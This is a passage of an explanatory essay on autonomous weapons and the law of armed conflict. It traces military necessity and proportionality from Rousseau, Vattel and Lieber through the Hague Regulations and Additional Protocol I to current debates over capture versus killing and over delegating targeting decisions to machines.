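# Necessity and proportionality when autonomous weapons choose their targets

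## Autonomous weapons and the rules that govern an attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A person decides to activate it, where to use it, and what type of target it may strike, and the weapon then selects which particular missile, vehicle or person to hit, and when. Warships have carried simple versions since 1980. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, and much of that time has gone to arguing over how to define them.

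Much of the argument concerns the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The two limits that matter most here are military necessity and proportionality. Military necessity permits only the force that is required to defeat the enemy and that the law does not otherwise forbid. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Applying either limit takes judgement, and lawyers, soldiers and philosophers disagree on whether a commander can exercise that judgement while leaving the choice of target to a machine.

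### How an autonomous weapon works

Before an autonomous weapon can attack, someone loads a target profile into it, which is a stored description such as a radar signature or the shape and speed of a type of vehicle. A commander sets the area and the length of time in which the weapon may operate, and an operator activates it. After activation, the weapon needs no further human input to select and strike a target. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, sound or radio emissions, and it strikes when those readings match the profile.

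The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, states in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that users do not choose, and probably will not know, which specific person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will occur. In this debate, "delegation" means leaving that choice to the machine. Limits on area and time narrow the range of possible strikes but do not remove the uncertainty. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires that a weapon complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or obtain further input from its operator.

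None of this requires artificial intelligence. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe that the standard definition covers purely mechanical devices, missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. They think it is too broad to be useful in debate. The breadth matters less for the rules on attacks than they suggest, because the difficulty is not knowing what the weapon will strike, whether a neural network or a pressure plate selects the target.

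The usual example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, dates its first installation to 1980, aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea. In automatic mode it works like this:

1. A search radar picks up a contact and measures its range, speed and heading.
2. The computer discards contacts that are moving away, that could not turn to hit the ship, or that fall outside a band of speeds which the operator can adjust.
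3. A second, more precise radar tracks whatever remains, and at close range the gun opens fire.
4. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, corrects the aim, and assesses whether the target is destroyed.

The target profile describes little more than an object that is fast, close and approaching. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, and its magazine holds 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of firing.

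Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, writes that Phalanx was automated because its designers wanted it to respond faster than humans can react. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. USS Gravely had roughly that margin in the Red Sea in January 2024, when its Phalanx destroyed a missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired and that had come within a nautical mile of the ship (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Phalanx is an autonomous weapon only in its automatic mode. It also has a manual mode, in which the computer recommends firing and a sailor decides.

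Something can match a weapon's target profile without being what its users intended to attack. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode, and it locked on to the chaff and fired without anyone aboard having chosen that target. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but no one was injured.

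### Piloted drones, guided missiles and targeting software

Most armed drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person watches the camera feed and picks the target. Other parts of the mission can still be automated. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, onboard software could correct a drone's flight path after the radio link failed, but operators selected the targets on their screens. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether it engages a target. So the same machine may or may not be an autonomous weapon, depending on how an armed force sets it up for a mission.

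Guided missiles fired at a preselected target also fall outside the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, places "fire and forget" missiles in the semi-autonomous category because a person identifies the target and the missile then steers itself there. Some of these missiles carry capable sensors. For example, an anti-radiation missile launched at a known air-defence radar homes in on that radar's emissions, but the international lawyer Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it only refines its aim at a target the operator has already picked. If the operator widens the search to let the missile attack any radar of that class within an area, it effectively becomes an autonomous weapon.

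The boundary is less clear for groups of targets. US policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones launched against a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones start looking for them one by one. It is hard to say whether a person still chose those targets, and the directive does not resolve the question.

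Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve and does not itself apply force. The Pentagon's Project Maven detects and labels objects in video and satellite imagery. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest what to bomb. Sari distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons because a person always makes a decision between its output and any use of force. An autonomous weapon applies force without that intervening decision, and it is legally a weapon, subject to the rules on weapons.

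The two technologies also differ in practice. A headquarters can draw on far more data and computing power than a munition can carry, so Sari expects that autonomous weapons will handle only the last stage of targeting for the foreseeable future, matching possible targets against a profile that people wrote beforehand. He concedes that some support tools may leave the operator with little to do except confirm. The legal distinction between the two technologies is clear, but it does not indicate how much thinking a person does before a strike.

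### Present use and how it is widening

Armed forces have mostly limited autonomous weapons to easy cases. According to the ICRC, they are typically used against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in position, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception, and their consequences were grave enough that states wrote separate treaties about them. US Department of Defense rules follow the same pattern, requiring senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding but exempting supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles against incoming materiel.

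These habits are now weakening. The ICRC points to swarms, AI in targeting and "offensive" types such as loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target. There is less evidence of offensive use than headlines suggest. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, as able to find and attack targets without an operator, but Ukraine is not a neutral source. A United Nations panel reported that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 engaged retreating forces in Libya in 2020 without a data link to its operators. The manufacturer disputes that the drone was acting autonomously.

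The United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, though officials have not publicly confirmed developing any, according to the Congressional Research Service. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In the same report, a Pentagon official insists that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On 2 December, while the command was still taking shape, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term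 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on its first deadlines.

### The rules, taken through one artillery strike

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out the modern rules on attacks. Some major powers, including the United States, are not parties to it, but much of it binds them anyway as customary law. Suppose an artillery officer whose brigade will attack at dawn receives a report that the enemy has stored shells in a barn at the edge of a village.

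Article 48 states the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. The officer may not shell the village to frighten its inhabitants or to punish them for sheltering the enemy, and may target only the barn, if it is a military objective.

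Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barn is ordinarily a civilian object, but it becomes a military objective if the enemy uses it to store shells for an attack on the brigade at dawn. Storing the shells contributes effectively to military action, and destroying them offers a definite advantage. If the enemy removes the shells at midnight and makes no other use of the building, the barn is a civilian object again, even though it looks the same from the air.

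Article 57 requires the officer to take precautions. The officer must do everything feasible to verify the target, and so sends up a reconnaissance drone to check for lorries and fresh tracks. Sari stresses that verification must come before any weighing of civilian harm, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, and a barn that holds only hay is not one. The officer must next choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, which here might mean firing a few guided shells instead of a barrage. If another depot in the woods offers a similar military advantage at less risk to civilians, the officer should attack that one. The officer must also give effective warning to civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. Here a warning would give the enemy time to empty the barn, so the officer could probably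 justify not giving one.

Article 51(5)(b) governs any harm that remains. It forbids an attack if the incidental harm expected from it, in civilians killed or injured and civilian property damaged, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If the officer expects the shells to wreck the neighbouring farmhouse and perhaps kill the couple who live there, the officer must weigh that harm against the advantage of destroying the enemy's ammunition on the morning of a battle. The article gives no formula for doing this. Many officers would judge this attack lawful, but far fewer would if the barn held three crates and sixty villagers were sheltering in the cellar next door. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the officer is judged on what a reasonable commander would have foreseen with the information available, not on the actual outcome.

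Article 57 also applies after the decision to attack. If it turns out that the target is not a military objective, or that civilians would suffer excessive harm, those responsible must cancel or suspend the attack. If refugees stop to rest beside the barn while the crews are loading, the officer must reassess the attack and may have to call off the fire.

The officer might instead use a loitering munition that has two hours to search ten square kilometres for ammunition stores. No profile of shape or heat will reliably distinguish a barn full of shells from one full of hay. Identifying objects that become military through their use depends on contextual cues that, in the ICRC's view, generalised profiles handle badly. This largely explains why armed forces have preferred missiles, radars and warships as targets, since these are military by nature and stay so. A profile for howitzers would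 ease the problem under Article 52(2), but the officer would still not know, at activation, which howitzer the munition would find or who would be standing next to it.

### Which proportionality, and whose deaths

In the law on the decision to go to war, "proportionality" means that a state's use of force as a whole must be proportionate to the attack it is repelling, and governments make that judgment. Of the two senses, only the one in Article 51(5)(b) matters for what an autonomous weapon may hit. It governs the conduct of a single attack and binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A state acting in lawful self-defence can break this rule by ordering a disproportionate strike on a village, and an aggressor's gunners can comply with it in every attack they make.

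The conduct rule is also narrower than its name suggests. Article 51(5)(b) counts only civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects, so soldiers' deaths are not weighed against the military advantage. If the barn were a barracks in an empty desert with two hundred conscripts asleep inside, the officer could destroy it without breaching this rule, even if the advantage were slight.

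Any protection for those conscripts has to come from two other rules. The first forbids attacking anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Ordinary sleep does not qualify. The second is military necessity, if it forbids killing soldiers whose deaths do nothing to defeat the enemy. The ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury would not protect them, because it only restricts how soldiers may be killed. An autonomous weapon targeting soldiers in that desert could satisfy Article 51(5)(b) however many it killed, so their protection in practice depends on what necessity requires and on whether the weapon can recognise someone who is hors de combat.

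## Rousseau's limit on killing in war and how it became law

The case for sparing those sleeping conscripts begins with *The Social Contract* (1762), in which the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that all legitimate authority rests on agreement. He turns to war only because earlier jurists had used it to justify slavery, and he gives it just a few paragraphs in Book I, chapter 4. One sentence there comes very close to the modern principle of military necessity: "war gives no right which is not necessary to the gaining of its object" (G. D. H. Cole's translation, reprinted by LibreTexts).

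### The argument against killing the vanquished

Rousseau was answering Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose treatise on the law of war appeared in 1625. As Rousseau reports the argument, Grotius and others held that a victor has the right to kill the vanquished. The vanquished may then buy back their lives with their liberty, and since both parties gain from the exchange, the slavery that follows is legitimate. Rousseau attacks the supposed right to kill, because a victor without it has nothing to sell. His reasoning runs as follows:

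1. Individuals are not natural enemies. People living in primitive independence have too little to do with one another to be either at peace or at war, and people living in society answer to its laws. Duels and brawls are single acts and do not amount to a state of war.
2. War is therefore a relation between states. A state can have only other states for enemies, because no real relation can exist between things as different in nature as a state and a man. Individuals become enemies only "accidentally", as soldiers defending their country.
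3. The object of war is to destroy the enemy state, which gives the other side a right to kill that state's defenders while they bear arms. When they lay down their arms and surrender, they become merely men again, and no one has a right to take their lives.
4. War gives no right that its object does not require. Sometimes, Rousseau observes, one side can kill the enemy state without killing any of its members.
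5. The victor therefore has no right to kill people who have surrendered, and cannot sell them their lives in return for their freedom.

Rousseau then accepts his opponents' claim of a right to kill, for the sake of argument, but maintains that it still would not justify slavery. The captive obeys only under compulsion, captor and captive remain at war, and the bargain between them creates no duty.

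The second step of Rousseau's argument, which relies on a difference in nature between states and men, is the weakest. A state fights only through people, as Rousseau accepts when he calls soldiers its instruments, so that difference gives the argument little support. The rule on surrender does not depend on this step. If the only reason for killing a soldier is that he is defending his state, that reason no longer applies once he stops.

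Rousseau was wrong to claim that his principle matched the established rules of all times and the constant practice of civilised peoples. The English jurist William Edward Hall wrote in 1880 that for the first 170 years of international law, jurists had taken it for granted that the subjects of an enemy state were themselves enemies. Dan Stigall, a US defence official, quotes Hall in the Lieber Institute's *The Rousseau-Portalis Doctrine* (2025), which traces the reception of Rousseau's idea.

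Rousseau does not address cases where the third and fourth steps give different answers about the same soldier. The conscripts asleep in their desert barracks have not laid down their arms or surrendered, so under the third step the enemy may kill them. The fourth step requires that their deaths help win the war, which they may not do if the conscripts are cut off from the fighting and have no transport. Lawyers still disagree about such cases.

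### What the unfinished work on war adds

*The Social Contract* was part of a longer work that Rousseau abandoned. Another part, on the law of war, stayed among his papers. According to Liberty Fund's *Rousseau on War*, a manuscript on the state of war was first published in 1896. C. E. Vaughan translated fragments of it into English in *A Lasting Peace* (1917).

Editors long treated the surviving pages of Rousseau's manuscript as separate scraps. *Möglichkeit und Unmöglichkeit internationaler Politik* (Bloch, 2010) describes how Gabriella Silvestrini and Bruno Bernardi put them back together in 2005. The paper, ink and handwriting matched throughout. Rousseau had folded each sheet once to make four pages, and the four sheets fitted inside one another to form a sixteen-page booklet. Silvestrini and Bernardi worked out the order from sentences that ran over from one page to the next and from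 the logic of the argument.

The booklet gives a definition of war, which *The Social Contract* lacks. War is what follows when two powers have each made clear a fixed intention to destroy the other as a state or, failing that, to weaken it however they can. The booklet also explains how an enemy could destroy a state without killing its members. For Rousseau, a state is a creation of reason that exists only through the agreement of its citizens. If that agreement disappeared, the state would immediately cease to exist, even if every field, house and person in it remained as before. An enemy who could dissolve the agreement immediately would therefore end the war without killing anyone.

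Rousseau adds that land, goods and people each have two aspects. Land is both the community's territory and the inheritance of particular families, and its inhabitants are both citizens and human beings. The rights of society rest on the rights of nature and cannot cancel them. This is a better reason for sparing individuals than the claim about things of different natures, because it explains what the enemy may attack in a person (the citizen in arms) and what it may not.

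Bloch finds only a few rules in the reconstructed text. A state must declare war openly. It may kill individuals only as long as they fight against it, and it gains no right to enslave them or take their private possessions. The parties must conclude peace publicly, and after that neither may kill an armed person from the other side as an enemy. The manuscript breaks off there. In the fragments Vaughan translated, Rousseau dismisses the laws of nations as illusions, weaker even than the law of nature, because nothing enforces them except the interest of those who submit.

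### How much the argument permits

What necessity permits depends on the aim of the war, so Rousseau's limit depends on what he means by the "destruction" of a state, which could seem to require almost anything. Nikolakakis (2024), in *Realist or utopian pacifist?*, and Bloch both take him to mean the destruction of the social contract, not of the people who made it. Nikolakakis adds that the victor must then propose a new contract to the defeated people, and that without one the war has not truly been won. A victor with that aim has good reason to keep them alive.

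But the same reading also expands the range of targets. If the enemy's strength lies in its citizens' will to remain one people, then anything that sustains that will is worth attacking. Bloch lists the government, its laws and customs, its property and finally its population. A general could argue that terror in the cities is the quickest way to break the social contract. The fourth step would not rule this out, since he would say that the object of the war requires it. Only the third step rules it out, because it confines killing to armed defenders. Bloch notes that Rousseau saw that an enemy may be tempted to attack individuals, the most vulnerable part of a state, instead of better-protected targets.

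Civilians are therefore protected from deliberate attack because they are not defenders. The necessity clause mainly restricts what one side may do to the other's soldiers. Rousseau writes that a just prince respects the lives and goods of individuals, but he doesn't say how many of them the prince may endanger while shelling a fort. In the introduction to *A Lasting Peace*, Vaughan first concludes that the whole civilian population should be exempt. He then says Rousseau would certainly have accepted sweeping limitations, for instance for a house in the line of fire, which is a sensible guess. In the example of the barn at the edge of the village, Rousseau's argument forbids the artillery officer to aim at the couple in the farmhouse, but it gives the officer no way to decide whether destroying the ammunition is worth their lives.

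Scholars also disagree about whether Rousseau meant to be humane. Some commentators have presented him as a pioneer of the law on conduct in war. Bloch objects that Rousseau derives every rule from the inner logic of war and needs no separate humanitarian motive, so his principles have less room to develop than modern law. *The Paradox of “Just War” in Rousseau's Theory of Interstate Relations* (2015) goes further, tracing his limits to the principles of domestic politics and to prudence, since a state that discredits itself by how it fights weakens itself. The prudential reading fits the fragments better than it fits *The Social Contract*, where the soldier who surrenders regains a life that "no one has any right to take". That claim concerns the soldier's rights and would hold even if killing prisoners were advantageous.

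### Vattel, Portalis and Lieber

Others had tied lawful force to necessity before Rousseau. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, credits Grotius with introducing the principle that lawful force in war has limits. According to Stigall, however, Grotius accepted that the law of his time let a belligerent kill anyone in enemy territory, including women and infants, and urged restraint as a matter of honour. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel came closer to Rousseau's position in 1758, four years before *The Social Contract*. Saxon quotes him as saying that the right to use violence "goes hand in hand with necessity" and never exceeds it.

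Vattel still counted every subject of the enemy state as an enemy, whom an army could hold for ransom or starve in a siege. Rousseau's new idea was that ordinary citizens are not enemies, and the influence of this part of his argument is the easiest to document. When the French jurist Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis opened a new court for captured ships and cargoes on 3 May 1800, he told its members that war is a relation between states, in which individuals are enemies only by accident and only as soldiers. The passage follows *The Social Contract* almost word for word but doesn't name Rousseau, whom Portalis had elsewhere attacked as irreligious. Portalis wanted to protect trade and private property, and he admitted that governments had so far refused to accept the philosophers' conclusions.

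Later lawyers took the idea from Portalis's speech. Stigall finds a French text of 1844 and an Italian one of 1869 that credit Portalis alone. An American author noticed the debt to Rousseau in 1871, and by 1880 Hall was discussing the two men's views as a single doctrine. Rousseau's claim about who is an enemy therefore reached legal scholarship through Portalis, but the sentence on necessity did not.

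The law on necessity has a separate and better-known source in the American Civil War. Francis Lieber, a professor in New York, wrote *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, a code of conduct for the Union armies that President Lincoln issued on 24 April 1863. Article 14 defines military necessity as the need for measures that are both indispensable for securing the ends of the war and lawful under the modern law and usages of war. A commander who breaks a rule therefore cannot plead necessity as an excuse.

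Under Article 15, necessity allows soldiers to destroy the life and limb of armed enemies, and of other persons whose destruction is "incidentally unavoidable". Under Article 16, it does not allow cruelty, revenge, torture, wanton devastation, or any hostile act that makes the return to peace unnecessarily difficult. Article 68 states that killing the enemy is not the object of modern war and that unnecessary destruction of life is unlawful.

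Article 68 closely resembles Rousseau's fourth step, but this is weak evidence that Rousseau influenced Lieber. Vattel had already connected force with necessity, and Rousseau's manuscript on the state of war was still unpublished, so Lieber could have known only *The Social Contract*. The code also contradicts Rousseau on the status of citizens. Under Article 21 the citizen of a hostile country "is thus an enemy", though Article 22 softens this by stating that armies increasingly spare unarmed citizens as far as the exigencies of war permit. Article 60 allows a commander in great straits to refuse quarter (take no prisoners) if his own survival depends on it. Saxon describes Lieber as a tough humanitarian who wanted wars to be vigorous and therefore short. This fits the code, which in effect treats necessity as a broad permission with a few firm exceptions.

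### The treaties and the Hostages judgment

In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of states renounced exploding bullets weighing less than 400 grammes. They reasoned in the preamble that the only legitimate aim of states in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to achieve it. A weapon that needlessly aggravates soldiers' suffering, or makes their death inevitable, therefore goes beyond that aim.

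The declaration's argument has the same form as Rousseau's, but he allowed a belligerent to aim at destroying the state, while the declaration allows it to aim only at the armed forces. This closes a gap in his version, because a general can no longer justify terror in the cities by saying that it will break the people's will. Saxon writes that the declaration repeated a principle of Grotius, Vattel and Rousseau. The American scholar Quincy Wright, whom Stigall quotes, saw in the preamble a limited application of Rousseau's and Portalis's doctrine. Both are later judgements about the content of the text and do not establish what its drafters had in mind.

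The evidence is firmer for the Brussels Declaration of 1874, an early attempt to codify the laws of land warfare. The second part of the Lieber Institute study reports that the Russian draft invoked the doctrine and that the German delegation strongly opposed the language. Diplomats evidently knew the idea well enough to argue over it, but the final text left it out. Stigall argues that the doctrine's spirit survived in the articles that separate combatants from non-combatants. He may be right, though a government could want those articles for other reasons.

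The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 drew on the Brussels text and on Lieber. Under Article 22, belligerents' right to adopt means of injuring the enemy is not unlimited. Article 23 forbids killing an enemy who has surrendered or declaring that no quarter will be given. It also forbids destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The regulations thus turned Rousseau's rule on surrender into a flat prohibition, without the exception Lieber had allowed. The international lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger considered the regulations largely based on Rousseau's doctrine. Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide", thought the doctrine was implicit in the regulations and called genocide its antithesis.

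British and American writers resisted the doctrine well into the twentieth century, partly because it threatened their navies' right to seize private property at sea. The legal scholar Jeremy Rabkin, quoted by Stigall, points out that the word "civilian" appears in neither the Lieber Code nor the humanitarian limits of the 1907 regulations. Sadun-Bordoni (2019) writes in *Rousseau on War* that Rousseau's theory codified the classical laws of war. That seems too strong, because the delegates at Brussels struck out the theory's wording, but Rousseau did give the later rules much of their rationale.

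An American tribunal at Nuremberg returned to military necessity in February 1948, in the Hostages case. The defendants were German generals whose troops had executed large numbers of civilians in the Balkans in reprisal for partisan attacks. The judges held that military necessity permits a belligerent, subject to the laws of war, to apply any amount and kind of force to compel the enemy's submission with the least possible expenditure of time, life and money. They also repeated, nearly verbatim, Lieber's phrase about persons whose destruction is incidentally unavoidable, which shows that they drew on him. The ruling also resembles Rousseau's view, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that he influenced it.

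The judges held that necessity did not excuse breaking a rule, even if obeying it meant losing a battle or a war. They also required a reasonable connection between the destruction of property and the defeat of the enemy's forces. One defendant, Lothar Rendulic, had devastated Finnmark in northern Norway during a retreat because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have judged the devastation necessary, given the information he had at the time. Additional Protocol I applies a similar standard to a commander's expectations about civilian harm.

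Both sides of the argument about killing soldiers have since used the judgment. It seems to license killing with the phrase "any amount and kind of force" and to limit it by requiring "the least possible expenditure" of life. The judges did not say whether enemy soldiers' lives count in that expenditure.

### When proportionality became a separate rule

None of these texts contains the modern rule of proportionality. The Lieber Code allows unavoidable civilian deaths, even if they are excessive. In the version of the example where the barn holds three crates of shells, sixty villagers are sheltering in the cellar next door. If no attack on the shells can spare them, Article 15 of the code permits the attack. Under Additional Protocol I, the officer must also weigh the villagers' deaths against the military advantage of destroying three crates, and will have to leave the barn alone.

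The newer test took half a century to become binding. In 1923 a commission of jurists at The Hague drafted rules on air warfare that would have allowed the bombing of a town near the front only if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Governments never adopted them. In 1956 the US Army's manual on land warfare forbade loss of life out of proportion to the military advantage, and the ICRC proposed a similar treaty rule, but states did not take it up. In 1977 Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I became the first binding treaty provision to contain the test, though it does not use the word "proportionality".

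The conference that drafted the protocol adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that its complexity would hamper defence against an invader. Some delegations worried instead that a rule against excessive deaths would appear to authorise deaths that were not excessive. Britain called the provision a useful codification but, as Rabkin records, did not ratify the protocol until 1998.

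The protocol mentions military necessity in particular rules, such as those on restricting relief workers' movements and destroying crops, and it protects anyone who is hors de combat. But no article states in general terms that an attacker may kill combatants only when their deaths are necessary. Rousseau's third step is now treaty law, but the legal status of his fourth is less clear.

### Whether soldiers must capture when they safely can

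Some lawyers argue that the fourth step is not a separate legal requirement. In their view, states weighed necessity against humanity when they wrote the rules, so the rules already contain whatever restraint necessity requires. A combatant who is not hors de combat is therefore a lawful target at any time, whether armed or unarmed, awake or asleep, and an attacker who breaks no specific rule need not show that a particular death was necessary. The US Department of Defense takes this view in its law of war manual, and many military lawyers share it.

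The ICRC took the other view in 2009, in section IX of its Interpretive Guidance on direct participation in hostilities. Under the guidance, the kind and degree of force used against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary to achieve a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. One example in the guidance is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and telephones targeting information to an attacking air force. The caller is taking a direct part in hostilities and has lost protection from attack. But if the opposing side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest the caller at no extra risk to themselves or anyone else, and then they should not kill. The ICRC was following its own jurist Jean Pictet, who had written decades earlier that soldiers should capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound rather than kill, where the result is the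 same.

Several of the experts whom the ICRC consulted rejected this part of the document. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, argued in 2010 that the ICRC had no mandate to write such a rule and had misstated the law. The most serious objection is that armies have always bombed barracks and ambushed columns without first asking whether they could capture the soldiers instead, and other governments have not treated this as a crime. A soldier in a firefight also has little chance to weigh capture against killing, and a rule requiring him to do so could expose him to prosecution for a decision made in seconds.

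The ICRC's defenders can reply that the rule, as drafted, hardly applies to such cases. It does not require soldiers to accept additional risk, and trying to capture an enemy on an ordinary battlefield nearly always adds risk. The rule matters mainly where one side already controls the area. Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2006 for civilians who take part in hostilities, holding that the army may not kill them if it can use less harmful means such as arrest. But the court relied partly on Israeli domestic law, so the decision is weak evidence of what the law of armed conflict requires for soldiers.

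Ryan Goodman and Michael Schmitt, two American law professors, debated the point in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2013. Goodman argued from the treaties and their drafting records that existing law forbids killing enemy fighters when it is manifestly unnecessary. He relied on the ban on superfluous injury, which most lawyers apply only to the choice of weapons and methods, and on Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". On his reading, a defenceless soldier can be in the enemy's power before being physically seized.

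Schmitt replied that the law of armed conflict contains no general duty to capture rather than kill. He accepted that an attacker may not kill someone who is effectively at the attacker's mercy, but he attributed this to the rule on persons hors de combat, not to a separate principle of necessity. In practice the two men differ little. Both would protect an unarmed soldier whom an enemy patrol has surprised and surrounded, but they would disagree about someone like the caller in the restaurant if the patrol were still outside in the street.

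The first view better describes what states have accepted, since its opponents can point to little practice in which armies treated capture as a duty towards enemy soldiers. The second view better fits the reasoning of the St Petersburg Declaration, in which the object of war limits what one may do even to combatants. An independent principle may therefore be a good proposal for the law but not yet part of it.

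The answer matters for autonomous weapons because a munition cannot take prisoners. If necessity applies only through the specific rules, a commander who activates a weapon against soldiers must make sure it does not strike anyone hors de combat, a status that is hard for a sensor to detect. If necessity is an independent limit, the commander must also consider whether troops could safely capture those soldiers instead. The conscripts in the desert would usually remain lawful targets even then, because two hundred men with rifles are seldom safe to capture. A single lookout might not be a lawful target if a patrol had already cut him off and could capture him safely.

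### Necessity as a choice between options

Philosophers ask what necessity requires, whether or not a treaty enforces it. The usual short answer is that a defender must choose the least harmful option that will stop the threat. Because options rarely divide neatly into those that will work and those that will not, the philosopher Seth Lazar compares their risks in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). Roughly, a harmful act is necessary only if, compared with every less harmful alternative, its extra protection justifies its extra harm, given the evidence the defender has at the time.

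Suppose an enemy observer on a ridge is directing mortar fire at a platoon. If nobody stops him, the fire will kill ten of its members. The platoon commander has four options, with invented figures:

| Option | Chance of stopping him | Expected deaths on the platoon's side | Expected enemy deaths | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Send a patrol to capture him | 60% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
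| Have a sniper shoot him | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shell the ridge | 95% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2 |

Capture does the least harm to others, but it leaves the platoon exposed. Using the sniper instead prevents three deaths on the platoon's side and adds 0.9 expected enemy deaths, which most people would think justified. Shelling prevents only another half a death compared with the sniper and is likely to kill two civilians. That is much harder to defend, so on these figures the sniper's shot is necessary but the shelling is not.

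The example also shows how necessity differs from moral proportionality, which compares an act with doing nothing. Shelling the ridge saves nine or ten lives and takes about three, so it may well be proportionate, but it is unnecessary because a better option exists. The legal result is the same. The shelling might satisfy Article 51(5)(b), but the duty of precaution in Article 57 would require the commander to use the sniper instead, because that spares civilians.

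Now suppose a patrol is already lying thirty metres behind the observer and has a 90% chance of capturing him, at no risk to itself. Capturing him would then protect the platoon as well as shooting him would, so shooting him would take a life needlessly. Both the moral account and the ICRC's guidance forbid this. Lawyers who find necessity only in the specific rules would permit the shot, unless he already counts as hors de combat.

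If the patrol's chance falls to 85%, capture means 1.5 expected deaths in the platoon, compared with one if the sniper fires. The ICRC's guidance then no longer requires capture, because capture adds risk. The moral account may still require it, since firing takes an expected 0.9 enemy lives to save an expected 0.5 lives in the platoon. To justify firing, the commander would have to count each of the platoon's lives as worth at least 1.8 times the observer's.

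Philosophers disagree about whether a commander may do that. Some hold that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have made themselves liable to attack, so harm to them weighs less. Others allow commanders some partiality towards their own troops. The law of armed conflict cannot adopt the first view without giving up the principle that both sides fight under the same rules. Article 51(5)(b) avoids the problem by leaving soldiers' lives out of the proportionality calculation.

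## The case that the decision to kill may not be delegated

Unlike the platoon commander who compared a sniper with a patrol, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against soldiers has no particular person in mind. Some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners conclude that it is wrong or unlawful to delegate the decision to kill, however well the machine performs. They appeal to the judgement that the law requires, the dignity of the people who die, and the need for someone to answer for their deaths.

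### A duty to judge each case

The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), derives a ban from the existing law:

1. The rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity do not sort people and objects automatically. Someone has to interpret them in each new situation.
2. The law gives that task to combatants and expects them to deliberate about the lives at stake. It does not prescribe a calculation.
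3. A machine only applies instructions that people wrote beforehand, so it does not deliberate.
4. A killing that no person has considered is therefore arbitrary, and nobody may give a machine the authority to carry it out.

Asaro illustrates the need for interpretation with the ICRC's guidance on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. To count as direct participation, a civilian's act must be likely to harm military operations or protected people, must cause that harm directly, and must be intended to help one side against the other. A villager who shoots a neighbour over a stolen goat meets the first two conditions but not the third. Soldiers may not attack him as a participant in the war, but they would have to know about the dispute to recognise that.

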